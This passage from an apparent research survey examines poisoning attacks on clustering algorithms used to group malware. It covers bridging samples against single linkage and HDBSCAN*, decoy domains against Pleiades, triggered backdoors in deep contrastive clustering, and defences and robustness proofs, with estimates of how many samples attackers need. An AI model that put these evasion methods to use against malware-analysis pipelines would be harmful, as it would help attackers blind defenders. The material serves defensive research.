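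The alternatives to SVD resisted this attack better. Against node2vec, the attacker had to cut the number of domain names to 40 to be sure of success, although a random combination still worked about 71% of the time with the original settings. Community discovery does not lose small groups, so the attacker would have to give every infected machine its own domain generation algorithm, which Chen and colleagues considered too demanding to test. But community discovery was also the least accurate of the three methods before any attack, so switching to it would reduce a defender's everyday accuracy.

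The experiment also tested an attacker with substitute data, which Biggio and colleagues had not done for the bridging attack. Every combination that worked on the small university network also worked on the telecommunications network, although the two shared only 227 failed names. Large networks are harder to compress accurately, so small groups are easier to hide in them. An attacker can therefore safely test the attack on a smaller network, but testing it on a larger one might make the attack look easier than it is.

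This result may not apply to bridging, because a bridging sample has to be close to particular samples in someone else's collection, while hiding a small group requires only a rough idea of how large the other groups are.

### One altered point under k-means and Ward's linkage

Nobody appears to have poisoned a k-means clustering of malware behaviour. The nearest evidence is *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms* (Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra, 2019), in which the attacker alters a single existing sample so that other, untouched samples change cluster.

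The attacker has the whole dataset and an approximate version of the distance measure, and can run the algorithm without knowing how it works. The method handles two clusters at a time. The attacker takes the sample in the first cluster that is closest to the centre of the second, and searches for the change to that sample that most alters the clustering, as measured by the same d_c that Biggio and colleagues used. A limit on each feature keeps the altered sample from becoming an outlier that a defender might discard.

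Chhabra and colleagues prove that such an attack can succeed against k-means. If the attacker moves a sample x out of a cluster with n members and centre c, the centre shifts away from x by

(x − c) / (n − 1).

The boundary between two k-means clusters lies halfway between their centres, so it shifts when either centre moves, and a sample just inside the first cluster can end up in the second. The effect is weak. In a cluster of 200, the formula gives a shift in the centre of about half a percent of the distance between x and c, and the boundary moves about half as far along the line between the centres. Only samples very close to the boundary are likely to switch, although each switch moves the centres a little further.

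| Data | Algorithm | Samples | Samples that switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat kernels | k-means | 140 | 2 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 400 | 5 |
| UCI digits, 4s and 1s | Ward's linkage | 363 | 24 |
| UCI digits, 9s and 8s | Ward's linkage | 354 | 21 |
| MNIST digits, 4s and 1s | Ward's linkage | 400 | 11 |
| MNIST digits, 3s and 2s | Ward's linkage | 400 | 2 |

The counts include the altered sample, so the k-means attacks moved one unaltered wheat kernel and four unaltered hand postures. Changes this small are hard to tell from the effect of different starting centres. Chhabra and colleagues do not report how often samples switch clusters without an attack.

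Ward's linkage lost more samples, up to about 7% of the data. One likely reason is that it builds clusters from smaller groups, so a change to an early merger can move a whole group into a different cluster. Even the largest of these effects is far smaller than that of adding two images to the digits clustered with single linkage, which broke three clusters into 100.

The experiments do not test an attacker adding tens or hundreds of samples to a k-means clustering with thousands of clusters, which is the case that matters most for malware. Many of those clusters would be small, and a few added samples could move a small cluster's centre a long way.

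### Attacks on neural clustering

Deep clustering trains a neural network to turn raw inputs into feature vectors and assign those vectors to clusters. Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) attacked five such models on image data. They trained a second network to add noise to each image so that the trained clustering model would put it in the wrong cluster. The model is already trained and the attacker alters every image to be misplaced, so this is not a poisoning attack.

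On CIFAR-10, which has ten kinds of object, the Contrastive Clustering model put 78% of the clean images in the right cluster, averaged over the ten kinds. With the noise, it put every image in one cluster, which leaves 10% correct. SPICE, the most accurate of the five models on clean images, fell from 91% to 35%, and the other three ended between 30% and 40%. High accuracy on clean data gave little protection. The equivalent for malware would be an obfuscation attack in which the attacker would have to disguise every sample and find program behaviour that produces the right noise.

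In *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) poison the training data by pasting a small coloured patch, the trigger, onto some of the images. The resulting model clusters ordinary images as an unpoisoned model would, but misplaces new images that carry the trigger.

This is possible because contrastive models are trained to give the same features and the same cluster to two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image. A patch that survives the cropping makes the two versions easy to match, so the network learns to rely on it. Images with the same patch then move towards the same cluster.

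Zhou and colleagues gave each kind of object its own trigger during training, then pasted the wrong triggers onto test images. The table shows the percentage of images assigned to the correct cluster. ImageNet-10 and STL-10 each have ten kinds of object, so guessing would score about 10%.

| Training images poisoned | ImageNet-10, clean | ImageNet-10, trigger | STL-10, clean | STL-10, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
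| 0% | 89.5 | 89.0 | 74.8 | 74.5 |
| 5% | 88.9 | 86.8 | 78.7 | 9.3 |
| 10% | 88.4 | 73.3 | 76.5 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 90.2 | 58.4 | 74.5 | 8.4 |

The trigger had almost no effect on a model trained on clean data, so the poisoning caused the damage. An analyst who tested the poisoned models on ordinary images would have found nothing wrong. The attack was easier to notice on a third dataset, pictures of dog breeds, where poisoning 10% of the images reduced accuracy on clean pictures from 36.6% to 25.1%.

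Three other contrastive models also lost accuracy on triggered images in ImageNet-10 at 10% poisoning, falling from about 90% to between 29% and 71%.

Zhou and colleagues say that the attacker needs no labels, but the experiment in the table used labels to give each kind of object its own trigger. When they poisoned only one kind of object, accuracy on triggered ImageNet-10 images fell to 80.5% instead of 73.3%. An attacker without labels might do less damage than the table suggests.

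The defence tested retrains the poisoned model to imitate a clean one, using a hand-checked set of images about a tenth the size of the dataset. It raised accuracy on triggered images from 73.3% to 85.8%. But it requires a clean model, and a defender who had one of similar quality could use that instead.

A bridging sample damages the clustering as soon as the algorithm runs, and analysts may notice that dozens of clusters have become five. A backdoor instead leaves other people's samples in their correct clusters and lets the attacker misplace chosen samples later. It also requires a network that learns its own features, so it cannot work against Malheur, which computes its features by a fixed rule.

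### Budgets and effects compared

The weakness extends beyond linkage methods, but the attack budgets can't be compared directly because an altered image, a decoy name and a bridging sample require different amounts of effort from an attacker. The studies also measure effects differently. The table gives results without any defence unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Attack | Budget | Effect | Malware data? |
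|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBSCAN | Crussell and Kegelmeyer: add bridging samples | Two per merger in the easiest case; up to about 1,200 added to 1,394 apps | Merges chosen clusters; a few mergers greatly reduce accuracy | No, Android apps |
| HDBSCAN\* | Cinà and colleagues' search, as rerun by Villani and colleagues: alter samples | Same as Sonic | About the same damage as Sonic, but much slower | No, images and text |
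| HDBSCAN\* | Sonic, by Villani and colleagues: alter samples | 1% of samples | AMI of 0.15 on digits | No, images and text |
| Spectral clustering in Pleiades | Chen and colleagues: add decoy names | One decoy per malware name | 84% of clusters too noisy; 0.2% after defences | Yes, network traffic |
| Spectral clustering in Pleiades | Chen and colleagues: remove lookups | From 618 names to 380 in the cheapest case | 75% of combinations evade clustering; 25% after retuning | Yes, network traffic |
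| k-means | Chhabra and colleagues (2019): alter a sample | One sample in 140 or 400 | 2 to 5 samples switch cluster | No, wheat and hand postures |
| Ward's linkage | Chhabra and colleagues (2019): alter a sample | One sample in 354 to 400 | 2 to 24 samples switch cluster | No, images |
| Five deep clustering models | Chhabra and colleagues (2022): add noise after training | Every image to be misplaced | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 78–91% to 10–40% | No, images |
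| Contrastive clustering | Zhou and colleagues: alter training images | 10% of images, plus a trigger on each new one | Accuracy with trigger: 73% on ImageNet-10, 10% on STL-10 | No, images |

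## What proofs and robust algorithms say about resistance

A proof can cover every sample an attacker might add, while an experiment covers only the samples tried in its search for damaging ones. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues called for bounds on how much a single attack point can change a clustering. Statisticians had already been studying this question, though mostly for outliers and measurement errors.

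### Dissolving a cluster and joining distant ones

*Dissolution point and isolation robustness* (Hennig, 2008) defines two ways to measure how well a clustering withstands added points. One of them, the dissolution point, is the smallest number of added points, relative to a cluster's size, that can destroy that cluster. Hennig decides whether a cluster has survived by comparing it with the most similar cluster in the new clustering.

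A common measure of similarity between two clusters is the Jaccard coefficient, the number of samples in both divided by the number in at least one. An original cluster counts as dissolved if its coefficient with every new cluster is 0.5 or less. By this measure, a merger dissolves the smaller cluster and leaves the larger one contaminated. For example, if one bridging sample joins a cluster of 100 to a cluster of 150, the smaller cluster's coefficient with the merged cluster is about 100/250, or 0.4, and the larger cluster's is about 0.6.

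A clustering method lacks isolation robustness if some fixed number of added points can join two clusters however far apart they are. Hennig derives results for single and complete linkage, k-means and trimmed k-means, among other methods. For these four, the results depend largely on whether the analyst fixes the cut-off distance or the number of clusters.

Single linkage with a fixed cut-off distance t is robust in this sense, because g added samples can bridge a gap of at most (g + 1)t. Its clusters can still have very low dissolution points, since one added sample is enough to bridge a narrow gap. Complete linkage with a fixed cut-off never puts two samples more than t apart in the same cluster, so no number of added samples can join clusters separated by more than t, although an attacker can still break its clusters up.

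Linkage methods lose this protection if the analyst fixes the number of clusters, because a distant outlier then takes up one cluster and forces others to merge. The handbook chapter *Robustness and Outliers* notes that a single extreme outlier does the same to k-means.

Trimmed k-means discards a set share of the samples, chosen to leave the tightest clusters. This removes isolated outliers, but pairs of outliers can survive. Gallegos and Ritter (2005), in *A robust method for cluster analysis*, construct data for a related trimming method in which two neighbouring outliers form their own cluster, however far away they are. Trimming also discards genuine files. An analyst who trimmed 5% of the 33,698 reports in Malheur's week of data would have discarded about 1,700, probably including the first samples of any new family.

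Isolation robustness gives Malheur little protection, because its clusters cannot be more than about 1.41 apart. If two reports have 35 features each and none in common, five added samples connect them at the cut-off of 0.49. Three of the samples contain all of the first report's features plus 10, 23 or all 35 of the second's. The other two contain all of the second report's features plus 10 or 23 of the first's. At the cut-off of 0.63, three samples are enough.

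### Small groups that overturn a clustering

In *Clustering Oligarchies*, Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues (2013) call a small set of points an "oligarchy" if it changes how an algorithm groups all the others. They rule out extreme outliers by assuming that no two points, including the added ones, are more than 1 apart. Malheur's data meet this condition once all distances are divided by 1.41.

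They measure damage by δ, the share of pairs of original samples for which the attack changes whether the two share a cluster. For k-means, they prove that

δ ≤ (8/α²) · (1 + 4|O| / (|Y|s²)) + 2kβ².

Here |Y| is the number of original samples, |O| the number of added ones and k the number of clusters. The largest distance within any cluster is s, and β is the largest cluster's share of the data. The separation α means that any two samples in different clusters are more than α times as far apart as any two in the same cluster. The added samples can lie anywhere within the permitted range, including the gaps between clusters.

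Suppose there are ten equal clusters, with s = 0.1 and α = 8. The bound is 0.375 if the attacker adds 0.1% to the data and 0.825 if the attacker adds 1%. Merging all ten clusters would change about 0.9 of the pairs, so at 1% the theorem rules out little more than merging them all.

The last term weakens the bound further. For ten clusters of equal size, this term is 0.2, however well separated the clusters are. Randomly reassigning every sample to ten new clusters of equal size would change only about 18% of pairs, so the theorem does not rule out a complete reshuffling. It does limit mass mergers of the kind seen on Malheur.

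Malware data are unlikely to meet the conditions in any useful way. In Rieck and colleagues' set of 24 classes, the largest has about 9.6% of the reports, so the last term alone is 0.44. To bring the bound below 1 even with no added samples, α would have to exceed 3.8. In the attack on Malheur, one added sample was often enough to merge two clusters, so those clusters were less than 0.98 apart. With clusters that close, α could exceed 3.8 only if no two reports in the same cluster were more than about 0.26 apart. Two reports that have ten features each and share nine are 0.45 apart.

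The theorem also assumes that the algorithm finds the best possible k-means solution, but whether it does so in practice depends on the starting centres. Ackerman and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for random starting centres, provided that the analyst runs the algorithm often enough and keeps the best result. Their formula requires about 81,000 runs for a 95% chance of success with ten equal clusters, and about 98 billion with 24. Far fewer runs may be enough in practice, but the proof does not cover them. Choosing starting centres that are as far apart as possible removes the protection, because the algorithm may then choose outliers as centres.

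Ackerman and colleagues prove that, for any degree of separation between clusters, there are datasets in which adding k − 1 points makes single, average and complete linkage put all the original samples into one of the k clusters. The added points are distant outliers, not bridges. They lie farther from each other and from the original samples than any two original samples are from each other, so the best-separated k clusters are the k − 1 added points, each on its own, and the original data.

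This result assumes that the analyst fixes the number of clusters, k. With a fixed cut-off distance, as in the Malheur experiment, the remote points would be harmless. The attacker must also be able to place points far outside the data. Malheur's distance doesn't allow this, because some malware reports have no features in common and are already as far apart as possible. The result shows that good separation guarantees little, but it is a poor estimate of what an attacker needs on real malware.

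### Robust linkage

*Robust Hierarchical Clustering* (Balcan, Liang and Gupta, 2014) presents a linkage algorithm that tolerates a limited number of malicious points. The algorithm compares samples by the neighbours they share instead of by distance alone.

The guarantee allows b bad points, which can be anywhere, and calls the remaining samples good. It requires that, for each good sample whose family contains n good samples, at most e of its n nearest good samples belong to other families. If every family also has more than 6(b + e) members, the tree contains a set of branches that matches the true families except for at most b samples.

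An example with two families, P and Q, of 100 members each and b + e = 10 shows why a bridge fails. The algorithm lists the 61 nearest neighbours of every sample and links two samples if their lists share at least 41 entries. A good member of P has at most 10 neighbours outside P, so a bridging sample can link to it only if at least 31 of the bridge's own neighbours are in P. Linking to a good member of Q likewise requires at least 31 neighbours in Q. The bridge would therefore need at least 62 neighbours to link to both, but its list has only 61.

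The algorithm then lengthens the lists and merges groups of samples. For each pair of samples from two different groups, it counts how many members of those groups are linked to both samples, and it merges the groups if the median count is high enough. If a group contains any good samples, at least three quarters of its samples are good. Between two such groups, both samples are therefore good in more than half of the pairs, so the bad samples cannot control the median.

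The limit on family size makes the guarantee weak for malware. The smallest classes in Rieck and colleagues' data have 20 reports, which allows b + e = 3. Biggio and colleagues attacked half of that data, where a class of 20 would have about ten members. The guarantee would then cover one poisoning sample among about 1,565 genuine ones, and only if no genuine report had neighbours from other families. The attack used at least 32 samples to reduce 40 clusters to five. In the newer data, the smallest label has about 56 samples in each half, so the guarantee could cover nine poisoning samples, or 2.7% of the total. But the two likely catch-all labels in that data may not meet the condition on neighbours.

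Robust linkage may resist many more samples than the theorem covers. Balcan and colleagues report that it did better than other hierarchical methods on noisy data, but they did not search for samples that would damage its clustering. It is also slow, since doubling the number of samples multiplies the computation by about ten even with the fastest known matrix multiplication. Balcan and colleagues therefore describe a version that builds the tree from a small random subset of the samples and assigns the rest afterwards. The analyst must also estimate the amount of noise in advance.

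Balcan and colleagues give an example in which standard linkage fails. Each document on one topic has a twin on an unrelated topic, and the two are more alike than any other pair. Single, average and complete linkage all merge the twins first and never recover. An attacker who can only add files cannot cause this failure, because it requires misleading distances between genuine samples. Average and complete linkage still call for caution, since they can fail without an attack when the features are poor. Balcan and colleagues also show that Ward's linkage, which resisted bridging well on images, can fail on clean, well-separated data if the clusters differ greatly in size, as malware families do.

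### Bridges under a density rule

Density-based methods try to stop chaining by requiring a bridge to be crowded. McInnes and Healy (2017), in *Accelerated Hierarchical Density Clustering*, describe HDBSCAN\* as single linkage with a different distance. The core distance of a sample x, written κ(x), is the distance within which it has a minimum number of neighbours, usually called minPts. The mutual reachability distance between x and y is

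max{κ(x), κ(y), d(x, y)},

where d is the ordinary distance. Two samples count as close only if they are near each other and both lie in crowded places. Cutting the single-linkage tree at a fixed height then gives the clusters of DBSCAN\*, a version of DBSCAN without non-core members. As *Lumbermark* (2026) notes, any samples left on their own become noise.

Suppose cluster P has samples at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and cluster Q has samples at 2.4, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2. The cut-off distance is 0.9. An attacker adds one sample at 1.6, which is 0.8 from each cluster, so ordinary single linkage merges P and Q.

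If minPts is 4, counting the sample itself, the bridging sample's core distance is the distance to its third-nearest neighbour. Its three nearest neighbours are at distances 0.8, 0.8 and 1.0, so its core distance is 1.0. Its mutual reachability distance to either cluster is also 1.0, which is above the cut-off, so P and Q stay apart. If the attacker puts another sample right beside the bridge, the three nearest neighbours are at about 0, 0.8 and 0.8. The core distance falls to 0.8 and the clusters merge.

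With minPts set to 1, every core distance is zero, because a sample counts as its own neighbour. The formula then gives the ordinary distance, so the tree is the same as for single linkage. Setting minPts to 2 gives the same tree, because the core distance is then the distance to the nearest neighbour, which cannot be larger than the distance to any other sample.

Genuine samples near the edge of a cluster also count as neighbours of the bridge. If the samples in P and Q were 0.02 apart instead of 0.2, and the edges stayed at 0.8 and 2.4, the lone sample at 1.6 would have 12 genuine neighbours within 0.9 and would connect P and Q at any minPts up to 13. Malware collections contain many near-identical files. In Rieck and colleagues' level 1 tests, each prototype represented about 34 reports on average. A bridging sample close to one report is therefore probably close to many of its near-copies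 too.

In a wide gap, the attacker has to add enough samples to make the bridge dense. If two tight clusters are six cut-off distances apart, single linkage needs five evenly spaced samples. With minPts at 10, the attacker can use the same five positions, with eight samples in the middle and one at each of the others. The samples beside the middle get most of their neighbours from it, and those at the ends count members of the nearby cluster. This raises the total from 5 to 12, or minPts + 2 in general for a gap of this width. For very long gaps, the number of samples approaches minPts/3 times the number needed under single linkage, because each sample can serve as a neighbour at three successive positions.

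The next table compares the methods on two tight clusters of 100 samples each, separated by a narrow gap of 1.5 cut-off distances. The attacker places samples midway between the clusters.

| Method, with a fixed cut-off distance | Samples needed to join the clusters |
|---|---|
| Single linkage | 1 |
| DBSCAN\* with minPts of 10 | 1 |
| Average linkage | About 200 |
| Complete linkage | No number is enough |

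Under average linkage, the added samples first join one cluster and then reduce its mean distance to the other to the cut-off. This takes about as many added samples as the two clusters contain together. The density rule requires no further samples in this example because the genuine samples provide all the neighbours the bridge needs.

HDBSCAN\* has another defence in how it selects clusters. It scores each possible cluster by how long that cluster lasts as the distance shrinks, rather than cutting the tree at one height. McInnes and Healy define density as λ = 1/distance, and each sample adds to a cluster's score the range of λ over which it belongs to that cluster. The algorithm then picks the non-overlapping clusters with the highest total score.

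Suppose two rows of 100 samples each are separated by a gap of 1, the samples within each row are 0.1 apart, and the nearest other cluster is 4 away. With minPts at 1, each row lasts from λ = 1 to λ = 10 and scores 900. The merged cluster lasts only from λ = 0.25 to λ = 1.

| Samples spaced evenly in the gap | Distance at which the rows merge | Score as two clusters | Score as one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
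| 0 | 1.0 | 1,800 | 150 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1,600 | 352 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 969 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 800 | 1,179 |

Single linkage with a cut-off of 0.5 would merge the rows after one added sample, while HDBSCAN\* would take five, because the bridge has to be almost as dense as the clusters. Families of near-identical files should resist bridging well, because they stay connected even at very small distances. Loose clusters have less protection, which may partly explain why Villani and colleagues could break HDBSCAN\* on images of digits by altering 1% of them.

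### What a higher minimum costs

A high minPts makes new families harder to find. *A Hybrid Approach To Hierarchical Density-based Cluster Selection* (2019) also uses minPts as the minimum cluster size, so a setting of five labels a family with four known files as noise. *Efficient Computation of Multiple Density-Based Clustering Hierarchies* (2017) describes minPts as a smoothing factor that can determine whether some clusters appear.

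A minimum cluster size leaves some reports unclustered. Malheur's own minimum of ten, for example, left 10.7% of the August 2009 reports in reserve for the next batch. An ordinary density-based run would label such reports as noise. Setting minPts to 35, to outnumber the average group of near-copies, would also miss the smallest classes in the calibration data, which have 20 members. An attacker could exploit a high setting by releasing a new family in small numbers.

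*Clustering in the Presence of Background Noise* (2014) describes this trade-off in general terms. An algorithm that ignores its input and always returns the same answer is perfectly robust but useless. Any increase in robustness can make an algorithm less sensitive to real structure, and the structure malware analysts care about most is often a small group of files that appeared this week.

### Checking each sample before admitting it

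Guralnik, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Hierarchical Malware Classification Systems*, keep single linkage but screen each new sample. They cluster the data with and without the sample, and reject it if the two resulting trees arrange the existing samples too differently.

To compare trees, they calculate a score called discrete entropy. Take the four samples used earlier, with A at 0, B at 1, C at 3 and D at 4. A and B join at a height of 1, as do C and D, and all four join at 2. Let the distance between two samples be the height at which they join. There are 16 ways to connect four samples with three links. Four of these have the smallest possible total length, because they use the links A–B and C–D and any one of the four links across the gap. The score for n samples is

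−(1/n) · ln(number of shortest trees / number of all trees).

The score here is −¼ ln(4/16), or 0.35. If an attacker adds a sample at 2, all four original samples join at a height of 1, so all 16 trees are equally short. The score then falls to 0, and the check would flag the new sample.

This score depends on the order in which groups merge but not on the heights, so it can miss a successful bridge. For two rows with a spacing of 0.2 and a gap of 1.6, a sample in the middle of the gap lowers the height of the final merger from 1.6 to 0.8. The score doesn't change because each row still forms before the two merge, but a cut-off distance of 1 now gives one cluster instead of two. Guralnik and colleagues also calculate a version that ignores all structure below a chosen height, which detects the bridge if that height is close to the analyst's cut-off.

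They tested the check on two artificial datasets, one with 60 points in two banana shapes and one with 51 points in nested groups. Each run began with 75% of the data. The remaining samples arrived one at a time, mixed with poisoning samples that made up a quarter or half of the arrivals. The check worked very well on the nested groups and less well on the bananas. The success rate also counts genuine samples that passed without an alarm and poisoning samples whose effect was too low in the tree for that version of the check to detect, so it is not a detection rate.

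The attacker in these tests used an imitation of Bridge (Best) and ignored the check. Guralnik and colleagues expect their method to work against any poisoning algorithm, but they tested only this one and describe the work as very preliminary. They also note that increases and decreases in different parts of the tree can interact in the score. An attacker who knew the formula could look for samples whose effects cancel out.

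An automatic check would also reject some genuine files that should change the tree. For example, a new variant may show that two clusters belong to one family, but the check would reject it for the same reason that it rejects a bridge. Sending flagged files to an analyst would avoid this but require more manual work.

### Clustering as a game

*Adversarial Clustering* (Wei, Xi and Kantarcioglu, 2018) presents ADClust, an algorithm designed from the start with an attacker in mind. It separates normal from malicious records when only a few have labels, 2% in the paper's simulations. ADClust uses the labels to find dense regions that look normal or malicious, then clusters all the data again without labels. If a cluster from this second pass contains both kinds of region, ADClust marks the overlap between them as mixed and leaves it for an analyst.

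It also draws a "defensive wall" around the centre of each normal region and treats only the records inside as relatively safe. A wall of size 0.6 would contain 60% of the normal records if they followed a bell-shaped distribution, so it leaves many normal records outside.

To choose the size of the wall, Wei and colleagues model a game in which both sides know each other's options and payoffs. The attacker moves malicious records some fraction of the way towards the normal centre, and larger moves reduce the attacker's gain. The result depends on who commits first. Under one version of this penalty, if the defender commits first, the defender chooses a wall of 0.29 and the attacker moves the records 78% of the way. If the attacker commits first, the wall is 0.95 and the records move only 20% of the way.

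Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker commits first and recommend walls between 0.6 and 0.8. That assumption may be too generous for a public malware tool, because an attacker can read the code and default settings before submitting anything. The defender then in effect commits first, and the calculated walls range from 0.29 to 0.83, depending on the attacker's costs.

The game includes an attacker who knows the defence, but it is used only to choose the wall's size. The simulations of ADClust drew malicious points from fixed distributions, so they did not test an attacker who searches for positions that would defeat the complete algorithm. The model also assumes that the attacker moves records towards a single centre, whereas a bridging attack places samples in the gap between two clusters.

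Part of the method could still help with malware families. An analyst can keep a few well-understood samples of each family and check whether samples from two families end up in the same cluster, which would show that the families have been merged. This check is easy to run and does not depend on how the attacker built the bridge. It can't protect a new family, because the analyst has no known samples of it.

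### Re-clustering on subsamples

A merger that depends on one sample disappears when that sample is missing. Analysts can look for such mergers by clustering many random subsets of the data, a standard test of cluster stability. If each subset keeps half of the samples, a single bridge is present in half of the subsets, and a chain of five samples stays complete in 1 subset in 32.

The attacker can respond by adding spare bridges. With five separate one-sample bridges between the same clusters, at least one survives in 97% of the half-size subsets. For a chain with five positions, placing five samples at each position keeps the chain intact in about 85% of subsets, but this takes 25 samples instead of five. Like a higher minPts, subsampling thus increases the number of samples an attack needs but doesn't rule it out. It also raises false alarms, because some real families are connected by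 only a few intermediate files.

For single linkage, an analyst can find one-sample bridges without random subsets by linking every two samples within the cut-off distance and looking for samples whose removal would split a cluster into large pieces. Standard graph algorithms find all such samples in time proportional to the number of links. Nobody appears to have tested either form of the check on poisoned malware clusters, let alone against an attacker who adds spare bridges to evade it.

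### Guarantees from 2025 and 2026

Recent guarantees for clustering concern other kinds of change. *Bilevel Models for Adversarial Learning and A Case Study* (Zheng and Li, 2025) studies convex clustering, which gives every sample its own centre. The algorithm balances keeping each centre close to its sample against pulling the centres together, with a setting γ controlling the strength of the pull. Samples whose centres coincide form a cluster. Unlike k-means, the method has a single best solution, so the result doesn't depend on a starting point.

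Zheng and Li prove conditions under which altering existing samples leaves the clusters unchanged. With equal weights on all pairs, γ must be large enough to hold each cluster together and small enough to keep the clusters apart. In their example, the samples form the clusters {0, 2} and {10, 14}. An attacker can move the sample at 10 to anywhere between 8.8 and about 22.7, and the conditions still hold for some γ. Moving it to −4 puts it in the other cluster.

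The theorem does not cover added samples. In the same example, the permitted values of γ originally run from 2 to 2.75. If an attacker adds a single sample at 6, in the gap between the clusters, no value of γ works. If the sample joins {0, 2}, γ would have to be at least 2 and less than 1.87. There is also no suitable γ if it joins {10, 14} or forms its own cluster. The original clusters might still survive, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

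Zheng and Li also examine the measure of damage that Biggio and colleagues introduced. If s of n samples move from one of two clusters to the other, the squared norm is 2s(n − s), which stops rising when s passes n/2. They see this as a limitation because they think moving more samples should count as more damage. But the clusters have no fixed names, so moving three of five samples gives the same grouping as moving the other two instead, and it is reasonable for both to have the same score.

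*Guaranteed Recovery of Unambiguous Clusters* (2025) gives conditions under which an algorithm will find clusters that differ clearly in density from their surroundings. In one of its examples, no single cut-off distance works because the gap inside a loose cluster is slightly wider than the gap between two tight ones. The conditions apply to the data the algorithm receives, so if an attacker has already filled a gap densely enough, the merged cluster could be the one that meets them. *Lumbermark* aims to resist outliers, not samples placed deliberately to exploit the algorithm.

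Research on resistance to poisoning has gone further for classifiers than for clustering. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) cites several proven defences against poisoned training data. One of them, deep partition aggregation, splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote. A poisoning sample can affect only the model trained on the part that contains it, so the size of the majority shows how many such samples the prediction can withstand.

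Cluster labels don't match across separate runs, but an analyst could take a majority vote across runs on whether two samples belong together. The analyst could keep a core of trusted samples, divide new submissions into 21 groups and cluster the core with each group in turn. If all 21 runs would give the same result for a pair of core samples without an attack, ten poisoning samples cannot change the majority, wherever the attacker places them, because they can affect at most ten runs. The guarantee would cover only the core samples. A new family with 21 files would have about one file in each group, so the runs would be unlikely to identify it as a cluster.

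## What corrupted clusters do to malware signatures

An analyst may notice that something is wrong with a mixed cluster, but a program that writes signatures treats every cluster as one family. *Behavioral Clustering of HTTP-Based Malware and Signature Generation Using Malicious Network Traces* (Perdisci, Lee and Feamster, 2010) describes such a program in detail. Biggio and colleagues attacked the first stage of this web-traffic system in 2013.

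### From web traffic to signatures

The system runs each sample for five minutes and records its web requests. After a coarse clustering stage, it splits the clusters by comparing the requests themselves, then merges clusters whose signatures are nearly alike. All three stages use single linkage, which did better than complete linkage in pilot tests.

To write signatures for a finished cluster, the system picks one sample at random and opens a pool for each of its requests. It then adds to each pool the most similar request from every other sample in the cluster. The signature for a pool is the ordered list of text fragments that occur in all its requests, with any text allowed between them. The system tests each signature on a day of ordinary traffic from a large company's network and discards it if it matches anything.

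In February 2009, the system sorted 4,758 samples into 235 clusters with at least two members and 1,264 single-sample clusters. It wrote no signatures for the single-sample clusters, because these would have been too specific. The other clusters produced 544 signatures, of which 446 passed the test on ordinary traffic. Those 446 detected 85.9% of February's samples and 50.4% of March's, and raised no false alarms on about 12 million requests from a second day of ordinary traffic.

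Perdisci and colleagues also ran 2,140 signatures from June and July on a company network for four days. They switched off 32 that raised false alarms in the first two days, and the rest raised 12 false alarms in the next two. Over the four days, four signatures detected 46 infected machines.

### What a merger and a split do to the signatures

Suppose two families, X and Y, each make three kinds of request. The table shows the fixed part of each request and what the families have in common.

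| Purpose | Family X | Family Y | Common to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch orders | GET /gate?id= | GET /task?bot= | GET / |
| Send data | POST /drop?k= | POST /logs?u= | POST / |
| Test the connection | GET /index.html | GET /index.html | GET /index.html |

If X and Y are in separate clusters, each gets three signatures. Browsers also request /index.html, so the test on ordinary traffic removes the signature for that request and leaves two good ones per family.

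If a bridge puts X and Y in one cluster, every pool contains requests from both families, and only the fragments in the last column remain. All three match ordinary traffic, so an intrusion detection system that used them would raise an alarm on almost every page anyone opened. The test on ordinary traffic prevents this by discarding all three, but then neither family has a signature.

A single member of Y would do the same damage in a cluster with a hundred members of X, because a fragment has to occur in every request in the pool. The bridging sample may do less harm than the family it brings in. If it is a copy of an X sample with extra behaviour, it still makes X's requests and so leaves X's signatures intact.

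Splitting a family has the opposite effect. Suppose four copies of X send the id values A17, A18, B42 and B47. If all four are in one cluster, the signature is "GET /gate?id=", which also matches a new copy that sends C55. If the cluster splits into two pairs, the signatures become "GET /gate?id=A1" and "GET /gate?id=B4", and both miss the new copy. If it splits into single samples, the system writes no signature for X.

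One comparison by Perdisci and colleagues shows how fragmentation harms signatures, although they did not attack their own system. They regenerated signatures after splitting the samples by their requests alone, without the coarse stage or the final merging. This produced more and smaller clusters.

| Month | Clusters, full system | Clusters, requests only | Next month's malware detected, full system | Next month's malware detected, requests only |
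|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | 1,499 | 2,934 | 50.4% | 38.4% |
| March | 1,779 | 2,352 | 38.1% | 25.7% |
| April | 1,167 | 1,485 | 26.4% | 24.2% |
| May | 2,593 | 2,805 | 46.7% | 46.2% |
| June | 2,537 | 2,719 | 38.5% | 36.3% |

Detection fell by about 12 percentage points in February and March, when the number of clusters rose most, and by about two points or less in the other months. April fits this pattern poorly, because the number of clusters rose by 27% but detection fell by only 2.2 points. The February signatures kept about three quarters of their detection rate even with nearly twice as many clusters, so moderate fragmentation weakens signatures but leaves them useful.

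There is less evidence about mergers. Perdisci and colleagues argue that clustering malware by its actions on the host computer can group programs with different web traffic, for example when criminals reuse one infection routine with different communication code. They expect the resulting signatures to be generic and to fail the test on ordinary traffic. Signatures from host-based clusters detected 56.9% of February's malware, compared with 78.6% for the full system when both used the same 2,038 samples. However, host-based clustering also separates samples with identical traffic, so mergers may account for only part of the difference.

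### The missing experiment

In 2013 and 2014, Biggio and colleagues measured damage to clusters but did not generate signatures from them. Nobody appears to have tested the whole process, from adding bridging samples to measuring what the resulting signatures detect. The claim that a bridging attack would spoil signatures is therefore an inference, and the later stages of a real system could prevent that damage.

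In the web-traffic system, for example, if the 2013 attack on the coarse stage merged X and Y, the next stage would compare their requests and probably separate them again, because the requests have little in common. The signatures might not change. To affect them, an attacker would also have to submit samples whose requests lie between X's and Y's. The later stages also use single linkage, so this should be possible in principle, but nobody has shown how many samples it would take.

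Perdisci and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate noise could mislead their clustering and their signatures. They suggest tracing how data flows through the running malware to find out which requests it needs, but note that attackers can mislead this analysis too. They leave the problem to future work.

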